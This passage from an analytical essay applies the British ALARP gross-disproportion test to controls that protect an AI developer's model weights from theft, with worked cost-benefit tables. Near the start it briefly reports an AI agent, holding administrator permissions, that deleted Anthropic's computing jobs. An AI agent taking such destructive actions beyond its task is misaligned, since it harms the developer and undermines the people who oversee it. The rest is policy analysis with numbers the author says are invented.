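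A developer can avoid some of this by making every permission expire unless someone renews it. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had reduced access. A regulator that hears this from a developer should ask how many people had access before and after.

Schneier's 2013 doubt about automation is less convincing now because AI agents can do much of an administrator's work. But an agent with an administrator's permissions is another insider, and the agent that deleted Anthropic's computing jobs shows how much damage one can do.

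### What the limits cost

The most obvious drawback is slower debugging. When a training run fails, the engineer who understands the fault may not be allowed to open the weights. The needs of frontier AI research also change constantly, and Schneier argues that in organisations with changing needs, giving people only the information they need can get in their way.

If 500 researchers each lost two hours a week to missing tools or permissions, the cost at $500 an hour over 50 weeks would be $25 million a year. The cost would be far higher if the limits delayed a major release, since a month's delay would lose about $285 million in profit by the earlier estimate.

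Limits on access can also reduce scrutiny. An engineer who sees only one part of a project may not notice that the whole is dangerous, and a colleague with doubts may have nobody to discuss them with. The limits also make it harder for outside researchers to study a model's internals. An interface can partly solve this by letting a developer give outside testers deep access without handing over the weights. HSE wants a company to count every risk that a measure reduces, so it seems fair to subtract from the measure's benefit any danger that goes unnoticed because fewer people can see it.

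The limits may also make it harder to recruit researchers, many of whom like to move between projects and discuss their work freely. As with lost customers, the effect would be smaller under an industry-wide rule.

Vetting the people who keep their access is cheap by comparison. Schneier puts the cost to the US government of a top-secret clearance at about $4,000 a person, so clearing 2,000 people would cost around $8 million. The checks also delay hiring.

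More seriously, vetting can turn into suspicion of people from particular countries. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026) introduced the accused engineer as a Saudi national before mentioning OpenAI. A jury took three hours to convict Ding of economic espionage as well as theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). But the judge later found that nothing at trial indicated that any of his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

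Nationality is also a poor way to find thieves. If 1 in 1,000 researchers from some country would steal the weights, barring them all excludes 999 honest people for each thief. Walker, Snowden and Manning were all American citizens with security clearances. British equality law treats nationality as part of race, so an employer that barred a whole nationality would generally break the law unless this was a proportionate way to protect national security.

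The gross disproportion test would largely leave out the harm to honest researchers who lose access or live under suspicion, because that harm does not fall on the dutyholder. It would count only once a researcher resigned or sued.

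## The test applied to all three controls

Two-person approval, limits on researcher access and an air gap all reduce the same risk, so the value of each depends on which of the others a developer already has. An example shows how the gross disproportion test accounts for this. Its inputs are invented, not estimates for a real company.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals a developer's weights, and that a theft would do £20 billion of expected harm to the public, as in the earlier pandemic example. The expected harm is therefore £1 billion a year. The developer can choose among three controls.

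| Control | Cost per year | Share of the remaining risk it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | £30m | 20% |
| Access limits | £220m | 15% |
| Air gap | £1,300m | 50% |

Each percentage applies to the risk that remains after any controls already in place. Two-person approval prevents £200 million of harm a year if the developer has no other control, but only £100 million if an air gap has already halved the risk.

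### Testing one control at a time

One way to choose controls is to start with the one that prevents the most harm per pound. CER's *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* (2013), written by Ireland's energy regulator for oil and gas companies, recommends ranking measures this way to find the best ones. It warns that the ranking doesn't show where to stop, so the test uses the disproportion factor, D, to decide that.

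| Control, in the order tested | Expected harm before | Harm prevented | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | £1,000m | £200m | 0.15 |
| Access limits | £800m | £120m | 1.8 |
| Air gap | £680m | £340m | 3.8 |

With a D of 1, the developer has to adopt only two-person approval. With a D of 3, it also has to adopt access limits, and with a D of 10, the air gap as well. A D of 2 requires the same controls as a D of 3, because none of the ratios falls between 2 and 3. Even with all three controls, £340 million of expected harm a year remains.

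The D of 1 is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, included for comparison. HSE's circular on hazardous installations gave inspectors a minimum D of 1 or possibly 2, because estimates may be too uncertain to distinguish a ratio of 2 from 1. An inspector following the circular would probably have required the access limits, which have a ratio of 1.8, even for a low risk.

### Testing the air gap first

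With D still at 3, the test can also start with the air gap. With no other controls in place, the air gap prevents £500 million of harm a year, so its ratio is 2.6 and the developer has to build it. Two-person approval is assessed next and is also required, with a ratio of 0.3. Once both are in place, access limits prevent only £60 million of harm a year, so their ratio is 3.7 and the developer may refuse them.

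Testing the air gap last makes access limits compulsory and the air gap optional, at a total cost of £250 million a year. Testing it first reverses these requirements and raises the total cost to £1,330 million a year.

The developer gets a third result if it tests access limits straight after the air gap, before two-person approval. Access limits then prevent £75 million of harm and pass with a ratio of 2.9, so the developer has to adopt all three controls. Of the six possible orders, four lead to two-person approval with access limits, one to two-person approval with an air gap, and one to all three.

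The thieves and the controls are the same in every case, and only the order of testing changes. A developer that disliked the air gap would test it last, while a regulator that wanted one would test it first. Oil & Gas UK calls this problem "option dependence" and warns that an expensive measure may be reasonably practicable on its own but not once a cheaper one is in place. It suggests also considering how certain each measure's effect is, and preferring measures that prevent an accident to those that limit the damage.

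That advice helps only a little here, because all three controls are meant to prevent theft. ONR prefers engineered protection to administrative rules, which favours the air gap over a rule about who approves requests. But that preference isn't enough to determine whether the air gap is worth an extra billion pounds.

### Comparing whole packages

The developer can avoid the problem by comparing every combination of controls at once. For each combination, it adds the yearly cost to D times the harm that remains, then looks for the lowest total. Including a disproportion factor in Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending gives the same sum.

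| Package | Cost | Harm left | Total, D = 1 | Total, D = 3 | Total, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | £0 | £1,000m | £1,000m | £3,000m | £10,000m |
| Two-person approval | £30m | £800m | £830m (lowest) | £2,430m | £8,030m |
| Access limits | £220m | £850m | £1,070m | £2,770m | £8,720m |
| Air gap | £1,300m | £500m | £1,800m | £2,800m | £6,300m |
| Two-person approval and access limits | £250m | £680m | £930m | £2,290m (lowest) | £7,050m |
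| Two-person approval and air gap | £1,330m | £400m | £1,730m | £2,530m | £5,330m |
| Access limits and air gap | £1,520m | £425m | £1,945m | £2,795m | £5,770m |
| All three | £1,550m | £340m | £1,890m | £2,570m | £4,950m (lowest) |

In the table, testing the air gap first gives the wrong result at a D of 3. Two-person approval with an air gap costs £1,080 million more than two-person approval with access limits and prevents £280 million more harm. The ratio is 3.9, which is above the limit of 3. Testing controls one by one missed this because each step covered only adding a control, not swapping one for another.

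Testing the best-value control first gave the right answers in this example, but it won't always. An air-gapped cluster depends on people carrying drives in and out, so the air gap should work better if two people have to approve every drive. Suppose the air gap removes 65% of the remaining risk with two-person approval and 50% without. At a D of 3, testing in the original order now requires all three controls, since the air gap passes at 2.9. But the lowest total is £2,170 million for two-person approval and the air gap, against £2,264 million for all three. The access limits passed early, when there was more risk for them to remove, and the method doesn't retest them after adding the air gap. With the air gap in place, they prevent only £42 million a year, less than a fifth of their cost.

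Mistakes like this are common. *Interpreting ALARP* (Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, 2013) looked at real safety arguments from several industries and found that many claimed a system's risk was ALARP because the risk from each hazard was, typically without justifying the inference. The inference fails when a measure against one danger increases another, as when protection against fire on a submarine makes drowning more likely. It also fails when hazards share a cost or a limited resource. A software-checking tool may be too expensive for one system but worth buying for several, and an operator who can deal with any one alarm may not cope with all of them at once.

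Weight security has similar problems. A secure room can support several controls, and the same few security staff may have to approve requests, search people at the door and respond to alarms. If a separate team assesses each control in its own document, the developer is likely to miss these connections.

### More than one package can be ALARP

Menon and colleagues also give a formula for comparing packages. A package is ALARP if the extra cost of every safer package is more than D times the extra harm it would prevent. When D is 3, three packages in the example qualify: two-person approval with access limits, two-person approval with an air gap, and all three controls. The six orders produced the same three packages.

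Every order led to a package that would satisfy the law, but some led to packages that cost far more than the law requires. The package with the lowest total is always the cheapest one that qualifies, apart from ties. If a cheaper package qualified, upgrading from it to the lowest-total package would have to cost more than D times the harm prevented, and then the cheaper package would have had the lower total.

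British guidance offers some support for a stricter reading. ONR expects a company to choose "the safest option or combination of options that is reasonably practicable". In its circular, HSE wanted inspectors to compare every combination with the same baseline, and it ruled out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". Compared with no controls, all three together cost £1,550 million and prevent £660 million of harm, a ratio of 2.3. With a D of 3, that combination passes and is the safest available. A regulator could therefore require the air gap even though it costs 3.8 times the value of the extra harm it prevents.

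This reading is hard to defend, because the air gap passes only if it is credited with some of the risk reduction from two-person approval. By the same method, a regulator could justify almost any extravagant control by combining it with a cheap one that is effective enough. ONR describes the test as weighing the sacrifice involved in "a further safety measure" against the risk reduction from that measure, which fits a comparison of extra cost with extra benefit much better. The common baseline is still useful because, like the table of packages, it stops a company from changing the starting point to suit each control.

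### Splitting a control into parts

What counts as one control is also a choice. ONR wants companies to consider partial options, and the £220 million for access limits could cover two different measures. Suppose basic limits, which remove people who rarely use the weights, cost £40 million and prevent £100 million of harm once two-person approval is in place. Strict limits, which also remove researchers who use the weights every day, cost another £180 million and prevent the remaining £20 million of harm. The ratio of cost to harm prevented is 0.4 for the basic limits and 9 for the additional strict limits.

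This changes the answer at every value of D. When D is 1, the developer must adopt the basic limits, although it could refuse the combined measure. When D is 3, it must adopt only the basic limits, although the combined measure was required. When D is 10, it must adopt the basic limits and the air gap. It can refuse the strict limits, because the air gap halves what they can prevent and so raises their ratio to 18.

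An air gap can be split too. Suppose isolating only the unreleased models costs £300 million and removes 30% of the risk left after two-person approval and the full access limits. That part has a ratio of about 1.5, so it passes at a D of 3. Extending the isolation to the rest of the research cluster costs £1,000 million and prevents another £136 million of harm, a ratio of 7.4, so it fails. Assessed as a single measure, the air gap has a ratio of 3.8 and also fails, so a developer that didn't split it would reject the part that passes.

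### Why the harm estimate matters more than D

The example assumes that a theft causes £20 billion of harm. If that figure is ten times too high or too low, the ratios are also off by a factor of ten.

| Harm per theft | Two-person approval | Access limits | Air gap, tested last |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 billion | 1.5 | 18 | 38 |
| £20 billion | 0.15 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| £200 billion | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

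At £200 billion, every control is worth its cost without any disproportion factor. At £2 billion and a D of 10, the test requires only two-person approval, as it did at £20 billion and a D of 1. The air gap's ratio of 38 exceeds even the largest factors in normal use. According to slides from a 2006 meeting of UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, the factor is "rarely" more than about 30.

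With a 5% chance of theft, the developer has to build the air gap if a theft would do more than about £76 billion of harm at a D of 1, £25 billion at a D of 3, or £7.6 billion at a D of 10. Harm of £7.6 billion corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 260 that a theft leads to the pandemic. D usually ranges from 2 to 10, a fivefold difference, while reasonable estimates of the chance that a theft leads to the pandemic differ by a factor of about a thousand. A regulator and a developer should therefore spend more time on the harm estimate than on D.

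The uncertainty also weakens the case for refusing a control. Under UKOPA's copy of HSE's 2004 checklist, if D is 3 and an input could be wrong by a factor of 3, a convincing refusal needs a ratio of 9. The air gap's ratio is 3.8, so the developer could call it grossly disproportionate on a central estimate, but would have trouble convincing an inspector unless the inputs were already cautious.

### Choosing D for this example

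A D of 3 is convenient for showing how order matters, but it comes from HSE's rule of thumb for workers, and the harm here falls on the public. HSE's circular gives a way to choose a better value. In it, HSE told inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately, and to require a measure if it was reasonably practicable on either basis.

The two give very different results here. If the chance of theft is 5% and the chance that a theft leads to the pandemic is 1%, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that 800,000 people die. Spread over the world's population, each person's risk is about 1 in 20 million a year, far below the level that regulators call broadly acceptable. On individual risk alone, D would be 1 or 2, and the developer could decline to install the air gap.

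The risk to society as a whole is above the limit HSE proposed for major industrial sites, a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. At that level, the circular set D at 10 or more. The air gap passes comfortably at 3.8, so the circular's rule requires it.

Adopting all three controls would lower the yearly chance of the pandemic to about 1 in 5,900, just inside HSE's limit. The chance would still be about 170 times the limit set by Ireland's CER, which is one in a million a year for accidents that kill 1,000 or more members of the public. Neither regulator wrote its limits for stolen weights, but anyone who believed these inputs would have to ask whether the developer should hold the model at all, because a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk.

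A lower estimate of the harm therefore helps the developer in two ways. If the chance that a theft leads to the pandemic is 0.1%, the air gap's ratio rises to 38, and the risk to society falls to 1 in 20,000 a year. That risk is within HSE's limit, so an inspector might also accept a D below 10.

CER prefers a factor of 10 for two other reasons. Risk estimates are uncertain, and small groups of workers would otherwise get very little protection. If ten people each face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and a measure cuts it by a tenth for ten years, even a D of 10 justifies spending only €2,400. CER accepts that this second argument doesn't hold when an accident could affect a very large number of people. It wouldn't hold for stolen weights either, so the case for a D of 10 has to rest on uncertainty and the risk to society.

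### The developer's own losses

So far the example counts only harm to the public. Suppose a theft would also cost the developer £5 billion in lost business. With the other two controls in place, the air gap lowers the yearly chance of theft from 3.4% to 1.7%, which saves the developer £85 million a year on average. Subtracting this saving from the cost leaves £1,215 million, and the ratio falls from 3.8 to 3.6.

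This changes none of the decisions. The air gap's ratio would fall to 3 only if the commercial loss were about £16.5 billion per theft. Counting the saving as a safety benefit instead would make the ratio 3.1.

Two-person approval has a much larger effect. It lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point. This saves the developer £50 million a year for a cost of £30 million, so even a company that cared only about profit should adopt it.

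Lost research could affect the result more than lost business. When lost production makes up most of a measure's cost, CER wants the company to do the calculation twice, with and without the lost production. Suppose £1,000 million of the air gap's yearly cost is profit forgone because research is slower. Without that £1,000 million, the ratio is 0.9, and the developer has to build the air gap at any value of D. Refusing to build it at a D of 3 would therefore depend entirely on a forecast of how much an air gap slows research. If the lost profit were less than £720 million, the refusal would be wrong. CER would expect a "highly robust and thorough argument" that the company could not install the measure with a smaller loss.

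### The break-even chance of theft

Nobody knows that the yearly chance of theft is 5%. The developer can instead work out how low it would have to be before the air gap became grossly disproportionate. Two-person approval and access limits leave 68% of the original risk, and the air gap halves that, so it removes 34% of the original. The break-even chance is the cost divided by D, the share of risk removed and the harm from a theft:

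£1,300m ÷ (10 × 0.34 × £20,000m) ≈ 1.9%

A developer that accepts the other inputs and a D of 10 has to build the air gap if the yearly chance of theft is above 1.9%, or about one theft every 52 years. Experts who accept the same inputs but put the chance at 3%, 5% and 15% would therefore agree that the air gap is required.

| Harm per theft | Break-even chance, D = 1 | D = 3 | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
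| £2 billion | Above 100% | 64% | 19% |
| £20 billion | 19% | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| £200 billion | 1.9% | 0.64% | 0.19% |

The 1.9% threshold applies to the chance of theft before the developer adopts any of the three controls. A developer that already has two-person approval and access limits, and estimates the chance of theft with them in place, should use 1.3% instead. If it compared a current chance of 1.5% with the 1.9% threshold, it would wrongly reject the air gap.

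The break-even chance also depends on how thieves respond. If the air gap led some of them to recruit an employee instead of attacking over the network, and so removed only a quarter of the remaining risk, the break-even chance would double to 3.8%.

### Where good practice overrides the result

Several of these results would never reach a regulator, because relevant good practice comes before any weighing of costs. Oil & Gas UK tells companies to consider only options that meet or exceed it. Of the three controls, basic limits on who can access the weights have the strongest case for counting as good practice, so a developer should rule out every package without them before calculating.

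Good practice overrides the result at a D of 1, where the cheapest acceptable package was two-person approval alone. It also overrides the same result at a D of 10 and £2 billion of harm, where access limits have a ratio of 18. A control that is good practice is required even if its ratio is high. CER notes that some safety equipment that companies must have costs well over ten times what it is worth, including, in some cases, a spare lifeboat on an offshore platform. Good practice also rules out two-person approval with an air gap but no access limits, one of the packages that qualified at a D of 3.

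A developer couldn't justify substituting the air gap for access limits just by showing that it removes 50% of the risk and access limits remove only 15%. ONR accepts a substitute for good practice if it is demonstrably equivalent or better, but access limits mainly protect against employees, and an air gap does little to stop an employee with a drive. Current guidance doesn't clearly support the strict access limits, which shut out researchers who need the weights, so the developer could still refuse those at 9 or 18 if D were 3.

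Two-person approval is so cheap that the calculation usually justifies it without an appeal to good practice. It fails the calculation only if the harm is £2 billion and D is 1. Even then, a developer that already had the rule could not use the result to drop it, because regulators reject reverse ALARP.

Good practice does not yet settle whether an air gap is required, so the calculation matters more for the air gap than for the other two controls. The air gap also has the least stable result, with a ratio anywhere from 0.38 to 38. HSE would not let a developer justify omitting the air gap with that ratio alone. The developer would also have to explain why it could not isolate part of the cluster, or why a strict cap on outgoing data would protect the weights nearly as well.
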